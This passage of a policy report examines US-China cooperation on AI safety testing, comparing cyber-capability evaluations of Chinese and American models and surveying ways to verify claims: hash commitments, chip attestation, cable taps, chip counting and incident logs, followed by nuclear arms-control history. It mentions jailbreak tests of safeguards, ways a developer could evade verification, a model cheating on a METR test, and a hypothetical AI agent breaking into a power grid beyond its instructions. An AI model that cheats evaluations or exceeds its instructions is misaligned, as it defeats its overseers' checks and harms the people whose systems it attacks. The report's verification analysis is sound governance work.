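Some of the similarity comes from shared methods. The Shanghai team ran its tests of AI agents with Inspect, a free tool from Britain's AISI that CAISI also uses, and both teams have used Cybench. Two competent teams that give the same public tasks to similar models should get similar results. Their agreement suggests that the testers are competent, but it is weak evidence that they have measured the danger correctly, because any flaw in the tasks would affect both teams' results.

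The conclusions are harder to compare than the scores. The Shanghai laboratory devised its own yellow zone, which doesn't correspond to any level in Anthropic's safety policy. It also tested Claude Sonnet 4 but not the stronger Opus 4. Both sides seem to test for many of the same dangers and to have found broadly similar results in mid-2025, but there is no good basis for saying that Shanghai confirmed Anthropic's results.

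Clark went further in the headline, claiming that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about that claim. The caution seems right, because a laboratory's choice of tests is better evidence of what worries its researchers than of what worries the Chinese leadership.

### Are CAISI's reports political?

A Chinese delegate could easily argue that U.S. evaluations of Chinese models are political. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation found that DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. The White House has instructed CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in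 adversaries' systems. Some American analysts share the concern. Asia Society describes U.S. assessments of Chinese models as "sometimes politicized" and thinks CAISI's link to them makes it an awkward diplomatic counterpart.

The best reply is in CAISI's methods and some of its less convenient findings. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI's publications on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no test of party narratives.

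Testers with no stake in Lutnick's argument have reached similar conclusions. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* compares a public monitor run by Beijing's Concordia AI with jailbreak tests by FAR.AI, an American non-profit. Both ranked OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards highest, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then Chinese developers'. Most of the reported difference between the countries disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded.

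None of this fully answers the charge. A tester who commits to benchmarks in advance can't pick the flattering ones afterwards, but may already know where Chinese models are weak.

The GLM-5.2 safeguard tests are also open to a fair technical complaint, because CAISI left the American companies' filters on, as they are for the public, but ran GLM-5.2 without any additional filters and did not test Z.ai's own online service. Testing GLM-5.2 without added filters is a sensible way to measure what someone who downloads the model can do with it. It does not show how well Z.ai protects the service it sells, and CAISI itself warns that results there may differ.

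### Who can test what

CAISI's staff tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running the model on servers they controlled. CAISI (2026) released the results a month after the model came out, despite a reported order in June to pause such publications.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) have since described this kind of scrutiny as a benefit of openness. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, argues that published weights let regulators, researchers and others outside the developer check its claims. Testers can also attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. CAISI, however, left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

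CAISI depends on the companies to test closed American models, and they cooperate. It measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions unavailable to the public, with the outer filters switched off.

A Chinese tester without such an arrangement has to use whatever the company sells to the public. If a model fails at a hacking task, the tester may not know whether the model lacked the skill or a filter stopped it, so Shanghai's scores for Claude and GPT-5.2 may be too low. The tester may also lose access overnight, as foreigners did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026.

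The strongest models may have no public version to test. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Instead, Anthropic let selected organizations use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that this programme has grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

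The request can be read as self-defence. Chinese banks and power companies will also face attacks by models like Mythos, and their engineers could repair more flaws if they could find them before attackers do. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might be useful for this. If the Chinese government cannot test Mythos, it also has to rely on Anthropic and on testers from the United States and its allies to learn what the model can do.

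The other reading is that China wanted to use the model as a weapon or copy it. A model that finds flaws is equally useful to attackers and defenders. Asia Society notes American concern about Chinese cyber operations against U.S. infrastructure and about "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Both concerns apply even if the think tank was sincere, because it might not control what others did with its access. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the subject off the talks' agenda and quote Paul Triolo calling it "politically radioactive".

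Amodei's refusal looks reasonable if the request was to use the model freely. Refusing a request to watch a test would be harder to defend, because an observer could learn how capable Mythos is without typing a prompt.

The imbalance also affects what each government would want from an expert channel. The Americans can already learn most of what they want to know about published Chinese models, so they have little reason to trade access to their own. But they cannot download Chinese models that developers have kept private.

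### Joint tests among allies

American testers work with government testing bodies from other countries through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which started work in November 2024 without China. Its aims include shared practices for testing advanced models. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST reports that it has published a list of key practices and open questions about measurement under that name.

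Two of its members, the British and American institutes (UK AISI and CAISI), together tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and shortly before its weights were due. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only a selection of hacking tests.

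They used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten runs. By the method used earlier for Mythos, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence that it is weaker than the best American models.

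Even these close partners have published figures that differ slightly. CAISI's own assessment, dated about two weeks earlier, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9. The joint report gives 24% and does not explain the difference. The difference matters little here, since GLM-5.2 is far behind the leaders either way. A similar mismatch between rivals could start an argument about who had weakened the model or tuned the harness.

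American and Chinese testers could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on how large a difference in scores they would ignore. They could start with GLM-5.2 and ExploitBench, both of which are public. Since both sides already use Inspect, they could compare their records run by run until they could explain any difference.

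## What experts could verify, and by which methods

Comparing scores on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 would require little trust. For a closed or secret model, each side would need a way to check the other's statements without obtaining the model. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, but most exist only on paper, and there is little sign that rival governments have tried any on each other. Design studies are good evidence of what a check would require and how someone might cheat it, but not of whether it would work against a government whose best engineers were trying to defeat it.

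An early paper by Yonadav Shavit, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed verifying compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips used. Later studies also cover models in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organization RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables that connect them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and espionage. Governments could use the human layers at fairly short notice, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until research has advanced much further.

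Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then, which suggests that the two presidents' promise about human involvement in major military operations would be hard to verify.

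### Four kinds of claim

People on both sides have asked for checks. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic has called for a "verifiable" way to pace AI development, and a post by the state broadcaster China Central Television demanded third-party audits of American companies. What a check would involve depends on the claim:

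| Claim | Method | Access needed | Secret at risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Test at the developer's premises or a neutral site | The model, with its safeguards off | The model's weights and attack methods; the testers' tasks | Failed attacks cannot prove inability |
| Whether the tested model is the one in use | Hashes, secure hardware, rerunning a sample of answers | Records from the live service | Customers' data | A few false records can escape a sample |
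| How much compute trained a model | Counting chips, rerunning parts of the training | Data centers and training records | Training methods | Hidden chips |
| What happened in an incident | Comparing both sides' logs | Records of the developer and the victim | Weak points in the victim's network | Logs do not reveal unrecorded orders |

A claim about every model in a country requires more checks than a claim about a single model, because the other side also has to look for undeclared models in known data centers and for undeclared data centers. Baker and colleagues point out that a set of checks is only as robust as its weakest one, because a cheat would choose to evade that one.

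### Testing on the developer's premises

The simplest method needs no new technology. Suppose that an American company says its closed model cannot carry out a network attack alone, and agrees to let a Chinese team try it. The visit might go like this:

1. The two teams agree in writing on the practice network and the test conditions.
2. The company loads the model on machines with no outside connection and turns off the filters that customers would meet.
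3. The visitors bring tasks that the company has not seen, and watch every run.
4. Both teams read the same transcripts and sign one record of the results.
5. The company checks what the visitors carry out of the building.

The main problem is that the company controls the machines and could have loaded a weaker model. The company takes a risk too, since the transcripts would show the visitors how its model breaks into networks. The visitors may be able to use their tasks only once, because the company could train later models on any tasks it sees.

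AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a far more intrusive version called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. The article argues that governments could therefore slow AI development without waiting for years of research on privacy-preserving tools. That is probably right as a technical matter. But Anthropic would not let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, so the company would probably open its internal messages to Chinese inspectors only if Washington forced it to.

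### A neutral testing site

At a neutral site, the developer would not control the computers. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that the two countries build, maintain and guard together, where machines can process sensitive data that neither side can see. Baker and colleagues describe a smaller version in which the inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, while the inspected side controls the building around them. The inspected side's guards would stop people from carrying out storage devices, and the room might need a metal enclosure to block radio signals.

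For the network claim, the American company would bring its encrypted model and the Chinese team would bring its secret practice network. The machines would run the test and release only an agreed result.

The company would be safest if testers received only a "pass" or "fail", because a foreign intelligence service might design a test to find out which software flaws the model knows. But testers often have to read the transcripts to learn whether a model cheated or got stuck for a trivial reason. If METR had received only a pass or fail for GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not have known that its result depended on how it counted the model's cheating.

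Baker and colleagues consider a compromise in which human auditors see a limited amount of intermediate output. They also suggest using AI auditors, whose memory the operators could wipe after each test. This would protect secrets better, but both governments would have to trust one model's evaluation of another.

Nobody appears to have built such a site for AI. Harack and colleagues list even a realistic roadmap for one as work still to be done.

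### Fixing a model in advance

A neutral site is of little use if the company brings the wrong model. Cryptographic commitments can prevent some kinds of substitution. They rely on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string.

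In March, say, the company computes the hash of its model's weights and gives it to the Chinese team. At the test in June, both teams compute the hash of the file on the test machine. If it matches the March hash, the Chinese team has confirmed, without seeing the weights, that this is the file the company committed to.

The Chinese team can commit to its tasks in the same way. It hands over a hash of the tasks before the test and reveals the tasks afterwards, so the company can check that nobody changed them in between. If the secret is short, such as a test score, the sender has to add a long random number before hashing it. Otherwise the other side could hash every possible score until one matched.

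The mathematics is mature and reliable, but a commitment shows only whether the file has changed since the company committed to it. A company could commit to a deliberately weakened model in March and present the same model in June, and the hashes would match. Companies also update their models, and even a harmless update changes the hash. Since a model's behavior depends partly on the harness and filters around it, the company would have to commit to those as well.

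### Hardware that reports what it ran

Matching hashes at a test site don't show which model is running on the company's own servers. Some chips can provide evidence of which model is running through "attestation". The manufacturer builds in a secret key that the chip's owner cannot extract. When the chip starts, it loads only approved system software, which computes the hash of the program and model about to run. The chip then uses its secret key to sign a report containing that hash. The other side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from March.

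*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that such a report lets an outsider verify both what is running and where. Verified hardware can still run a dangerous model, and the paper warns that governing an AI agent also requires checking its capabilities.

Parts of this technology already exist. Nvidia sells AI chips with these features, and Huawei and other companies have built or announced their own versions. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. That makes attestation one of the better-developed technical methods, but the pilot's partners had no reason to attack each other's chips.

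A hostile government would try to break the chip security that attestation depends on. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers on low budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that attackers can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use and timing. It concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before governments can rely on it.

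The Chinese team would also have to trust what the American company Nvidia says about its chips, and an American team would have to trust Huawei. According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

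### Checking the live service from outside the chip

External devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can keep them simple and both sides can inspect them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a device that would sit on every data cable between a data center and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the other country. A splitter in the optical fiber would let the company running the data center see exactly what the device sends and check that no customer data goes out with the hashes.

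The company keeps the original records. Later, the other side picks some hashes at random, and the company must produce the matching requests and answers at a secure site. Machines there rerun the requests on the committed model and compare the new answers with the recorded ones.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the chance of catching a company is about 96% if it falsified one record in a thousand, but only about 0.3% if it falsified one in a million. Sampling should therefore catch a company that routinely serves a different model from the one it tested, but it could easily miss a handful of cyberattacks.

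The comparison is also imperfect because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same request. The two sides have to agree on how much difference to accept, and a cheat can use that allowance to hide information. The device would not prevent secret computing inside the building, only make it hard to get the results out through the cables, so inspectors would still have to watch the doors.

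This remains a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus modest materials. Harack and colleagues think external devices might take as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, partly because the strongest taps they consider would sit between individual AI chips, where engineers would have to redesign or modify some of the most advanced equipment in the data center. Taps at the edge of the building are easier to install but reveal less about the activity inside.

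### Counting chips and data centers

Checking claims about compute most resembles traditional arms control, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Suppose two governments promise not to train any model with 10^26 FLOP or more. How many chips would one of them need to break the promise in 90 days?

A chip that can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, would average 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second if training used 40% of its capacity. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time would therefore take about 32,000 chips.

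Such a site would draw about 32 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can find most AI data centers above 10 megawatts if nobody tries to hide them, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. The 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single analysis, in which a program recognized every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones.

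Large training is therefore hard to hide, but a determined government might manage it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the top of that range would be difficult. A government could also train on only about 8,000 chips by taking a year, or split the work among several small sites. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that splitting would lose little efficiency.

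To account for compute, each government would first declare its data centers and chips. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. That is feasible while so few companies can make the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors.

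Power meters and other sensors would then help show whether the declared work explained all the computing. Baker and colleagues expect that a secret workload would make the declared ones look too slow or the power use look too high. The margin of error would have to be small, because a company with a million declared chips could divert 32,000 of them to a secret project and its accounts would be off by only about 3%.

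Chips already in circulation leave another gap in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying the company. If these were as fast as the chip in the example, they could handle about 35 such training runs at once. Most of them are probably doing ordinary work, but an inspector would have to find them to confirm that.

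Counting chips shows what a country could have trained. To check the compute used for a particular model, inspectors could rerun random parts of its training, an idea that Shavit also explored. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and commit to each with a hash. Inspectors would then choose a few intervals, repeat the training for each at a secure site, and check whether the result roughly matched the next copy. A dishonest developer might still forge records of training that never happened, and Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

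### From compute to capability

Experts could not determine what a model can do from its training compute alone, even if they knew the exact figure. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models with the same number of FLOP, and further training can add skills to a finished model. A developer that distills a much larger model can also produce a capable one with relatively little training compute of its own. Capability also depends on how much computing a model does during use, as AISI found in hacking tests with different token limits.

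Any limit would therefore have to come down over time, and would get harder to enforce as it fell. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that cap training compute at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a halt led by the United States and China. At 10^24 FLOP, the calculation above gives about 320 chips, which would fit in four shipping containers with ordinary-looking cooling units.

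A pause in AI development would also become easier to cheat on the longer it lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute would keep growing while both countries obeyed the pause. A government that broke the agreement later would therefore need less time to match the most advanced AI from before the pause.

### What happened in an incident

Experts investigating an incident can at least examine records of what happened. Suppose that an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Washington says that nobody ordered it. The power company's logs should show when the intruder arrived, where it connected from and what it touched. The developer's transcripts should show the agent's instructions and every command it issued. If the two records match closely, investigators can be fairly sure which agent was responsible. They could also rerun the agent several times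 with the same instructions to see whether it went beyond them again.

Each side would have to reveal sensitive information. China would expose weak points in a power company's network, and the American developer would expose how it trains and monitors its agents. Either side could edit its logs before sharing them. A developer could make later edits detectable by hashing its logs every hour and giving the hashes to an outside party, but it would have to start before anything went wrong.

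Washington's claim that nobody ordered the attack is harder to verify. An officer could have asked for it in a conversation that no computer recorded, so even complete and unaltered logs could make the claim more plausible but not prove it. Baker and colleagues suggest that whether a government reports a violation can be a further clue. A government would probably notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners did, so its silence might point to complicity. By the same reasoning, a prompt warning through the incident channel would be modest evidence of good faith.

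According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was still not operational in mid-November, and the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and to let the Chinese side ask questions. A briefing alone would have left China dependent on the American account, but Hugging Face presumably has its own server logs, which could be used to check parts of that account.

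### The objection that AI has no naval tonnage

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors limited government, thinks the two countries should talk about AI but sign no agreements. *AI Dialogue with China* begins with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships by tonnage. R Street sees no equivalent measure for AI, because a model's parameter count reveals little about its capability. It adds that a research program that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that violates it, so an honest country would hold back while the other gained an advantage.

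This objection is strong against any promise about a country's total AI capability, because there is no agreed unit for capability and neither side can test a model whose existence the other has concealed. It also applies to much of AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, from whistleblowers and search warrants to reviews of training code. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready and that others may turn out to be undesirable.

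Narrower claims are easier to verify. Experts can check whether two hashes match without measuring capability, and if a model completes an attack in front of both teams, that disproves the claim that it can't. Compute can be measured in FLOP. This is a poor guide to what a model can do, but tonnage was also only a rough guide to a navy's strength. Satellite images may not distinguish a compliant data center from a violating one, but an inspector who can rerun a sample of its work may be able to.

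R Street's historical cases also support its argument less than they first appear to. Japan left the naval treaty system openly in 1934, so better verification would not have kept it in. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but that treaty had no inspections. The Soviet case is a good reason not to sign an AI agreement before the means to verify it exist, and most do not exist yet.

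*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, suggests that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. R Street supports crisis channels and voluntary norms. A joint test or a deposited hash would fit that kind of dialogue, because neither requires anyone to slow down.

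## What scientists contributed to nuclear arms control

In 1958, the American and Soviet governments first asked scientists whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. Most methods for doing so existed only on paper at the time, as most methods for verifying claims about AI do today. Over the next forty years, scientists from rival countries designed a worldwide monitoring network, placed instruments near each other's test sites and practiced safeguarding nuclear material together. These cases show what such work has needed and what has stopped it, but they are few, and many of the accounts come from scientists who took part and had a personal reason to believe that their work mattered.

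### The Geneva experts of 1958

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. A deep underground explosion may be detectable only because it shakes the ground, as earthquakes also do. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether a monitoring system could distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes.

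The experts proposed about 180 control posts around the world. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, written that December, quotes their estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would be indistinguishable from a deep explosion of about five kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of those events. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year once negotiations on a ban began.

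The experts had measurements from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier. In October 1958, the United States set off several more, including one of 5 kilotons and one of 22. These produced weaker signals than the experts had predicted from the Rainier data. As a result, many more earthquakes could be mistaken for a test of a given size. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Another American panel looked for ways to improve the system without adding posts, but the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* states that the panel's estimates also relied on a small sample of explosions.

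The Soviet delegation now had to consider data that only Americans had collected and that made a treaty harder to reach. Experts' disagreements increasingly followed their governments' interests. In the 1959 technical talks on detecting nuclear tests in space, whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviet scientists argued that verification would be easier than the Americans believed. Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who led the American side, concluded that separating the science from the politics had been "essentially a failure" (quoted in *Controlled Exchanges*, Wang's 2019 history of scientists' role in arms control).

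The American scientists were not neutral at first either. According to Wang, Eisenhower's science advisers recommended pursuing a test ban partly because it would preserve the American lead in weapon design. By July 1960, they were telling him that the choice was "purely political".

The 180 posts were never built. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where they were hardest to detect. Wang attributes the treaty to a change in political thinking after the Cuban Missile Crisis rather than to new technology, although Panofsky believed that the ban on tests in space owed a lot to the 1959 talks.

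Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, find that by the late 1960s seismologists had achieved the monitoring capability negotiators had wanted in 1963. Countries did not sign a comprehensive test ban until 1996, so limits in the science cannot explain most of the delay.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

The next group of experts had a narrower task and much more time. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on July 22, 1976, after Sweden proposed international cooperation on monitoring a test ban. The group worked out how countries could exchange and analyze seismic records, and left diplomats to decide whether the result would be good enough for a treaty.

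That division of labor helped the group keep working when relations were bad. In 1984, when American and Soviet leaders were barely speaking, the group's chairman, Ola Dahlman, told the Conference on Disarmament that its members had unanimously adopted their third report. Dahlman still chaired the group at its 32nd session in 1991.

The group also tested its ideas in three worldwide trials. In 1984, the participating countries mainly sent each other measurements taken from their records, such as wave arrival times. In 1991, they also exchanged the recorded waves. In the third trial, which began in 1995, a prototype data center collected and analyzed signals as they came in. *GSETT 3* (1994), a paper written during the planning, describes the trial as an unprecedented effort to test rapid data collection under realistic operating conditions.

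When countries began negotiating a comprehensive ban in 1994, they could therefore use a network design that seismologists had already tested. Ringdal (1996) judges that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies, largely because of the group's work. He is not a neutral source, since he was the group's scientific secretary throughout its twenty years. But his claim is plausible, because no comparable group had spent two decades testing the other three technologies.

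The trials could test the accuracy of seismometers, but they could not settle whether a government should let foreign inspectors dig at its test site. At the start of the negotiations, the United States and China disagreed about such on-site inspections and about using each country's own intelligence systems as evidence. Medeiros (2001) says their positions looked irreconcilable. The two countries signed the treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

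### Instruments at the test sites

Private scientists got instruments near a Soviet test site before the American government did. On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place three American seismic stations near the test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They also planned Soviet stations in the United States. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, reports that university researchers had the first Kazakh station working on July 9.

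A leading Soviet scientist told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the project was meant to convince skeptics that monitors inside the Soviet Union could verify a test ban. The first station provided little evidence of this because the Soviet Union had paused its tests, so there was no explosion to detect. But it did show that the Soviet government would let Americans install instruments in a region it had kept closed.

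The scientists could do nothing in Kazakhstan without permission from the Soviet government, which already wanted a test ban. Amramina and Pilipenko therefore give them a little too much credit when they argue, in a Russian history of the project, that non-governmental organizations can achieve what politicians cannot.

The two governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and some American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They estimated the yield of Soviet explosions from readings at distant seismic stations, using the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The value of *a* depends on the rock. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the hard, old rock of eastern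 Kazakhstan than through the ground in Nevada, so an explosion of the same yield produces a larger magnitude at distant stations when it takes place in Kazakhstan.

A small error in *a* causes a large error in the estimated yield. If *b* is 0.75 and an analyst sets *a* too low by 0.3, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal 150-kiloton test looks like an illegal one of about 380 kilotons.

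In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. They ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they calculated the yield from its speed, without relying on distant signals. Both countries also recorded the seismic waves from each explosion and could use them to calibrate their formulas for estimating yield. In 1990, they signed new verification rules that included on-site measurements, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force. Greatly improved relations between the two governments helped make this possible, and the tests gave them a specific method to write into the rules.

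### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The closest precedent for a U.S.-China AI channel is the exchange between the two countries' nuclear scientists. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces the exchange to Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University with close ties to China's weapons program. Yang visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1978 and later arranged for Americans to see Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and writes as a participant who helped create the exchange.

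These early visits were useful to American intelligence. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, toured Lop Nur in 1982 and brought home rock samples for his old colleagues to analyze. Of the five Americans who went in 1990, three were associated with intelligence analysis, and Hecker believes their hosts knew it. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that what the visitors learned about the geology and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

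In July 1994, the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up a formal exchange. The American participants came from the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their main counterpart was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research center, joined later.

Yang had advised Hecker to come either as a scientist, who could deal directly with CAEP, or as an official, who had to go through the defense authorities, with "no mixing" of the two. The program more or less followed this advice. According to Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, government officials stayed out of the exchanges but supervised them closely. Six American agencies sat on the oversight group, which the State Department chaired, and CAEP needed final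 approval from the Chinese defense authorities. Each side contributed its own work and equipment, and no American money went to China.

Hecker thought the supervision was stifling. Washington restricted the early work to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material, and the laboratories lost the close contact with Chinese weapons designers that they had built through visits. In 2004, Hu Side, the former director of CAEP, told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on safeguarding material and related subjects. The Chinese scientists had wanted to collaborate on basic physics.

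Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. That August, 18 CAEP scientists traveled 28 hours to Beijing for a workshop on controlling nuclear exports. Prindle, who managed Sandia's China programs, quotes a CAEP representative as concluding that "the government has to listen to us." The two sides also drafted a glossary of terms for protecting nuclear material.

Their main project was a week-long demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 1998. (Hecker dates it to June, while Prindle, writing beforehand, expected it in July.) It addressed how a country can know that nobody has removed plutonium or enriched uranium from its stores. The Chinese side supplied a vault-like room, real nuclear material and instruments that measure it without opening the container. Some count neutrons that arrive almost simultaneously, a sign of fission, and use the count to estimate how much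 material is inside.

The American side supplied sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software. The connected system let staff check who had entered the room and whether the measured amount still matched the accounting records. The audience was Chinese officials and people from the nuclear industry who might adopt such a system.

The demonstration was an exchange of methods with some joint testing, two jobs that AI experts might also do. It did not verify any claim about China's weapons, and neither side had to reveal how its own weapons worked.

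The exchange's effect on Chinese practice is difficult to measure. Hecker saw lax or non-existent security at the institute in 1994 and dramatic improvement over some 40 later visits to China. But he also credits China's work with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the exchange can account for only part of the improvement.

The Chinese side also turned down a 1996 American proposal that both countries record blasts from their mines, so that analysts would not mistake them for nuclear tests. CAEP said that this was outside its area of work. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had conducted China's nuclear tests, worried that the data would help others calculate the yields of past tests. The fear was reasonable, because better knowledge of how seismic waves travel through Chinese rock would have allowed American analysts to correct their old recordings.

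### The Cox Report

In 1995, a Chinese man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead. In 1998, the House of Representatives formed a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate transfers of missile and space technology, and that October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In a classified report in January 1999, it concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

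The New York Times made the story public on March 6, 1999. Two days later, the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker still regards Lee's security breaches as egregious.

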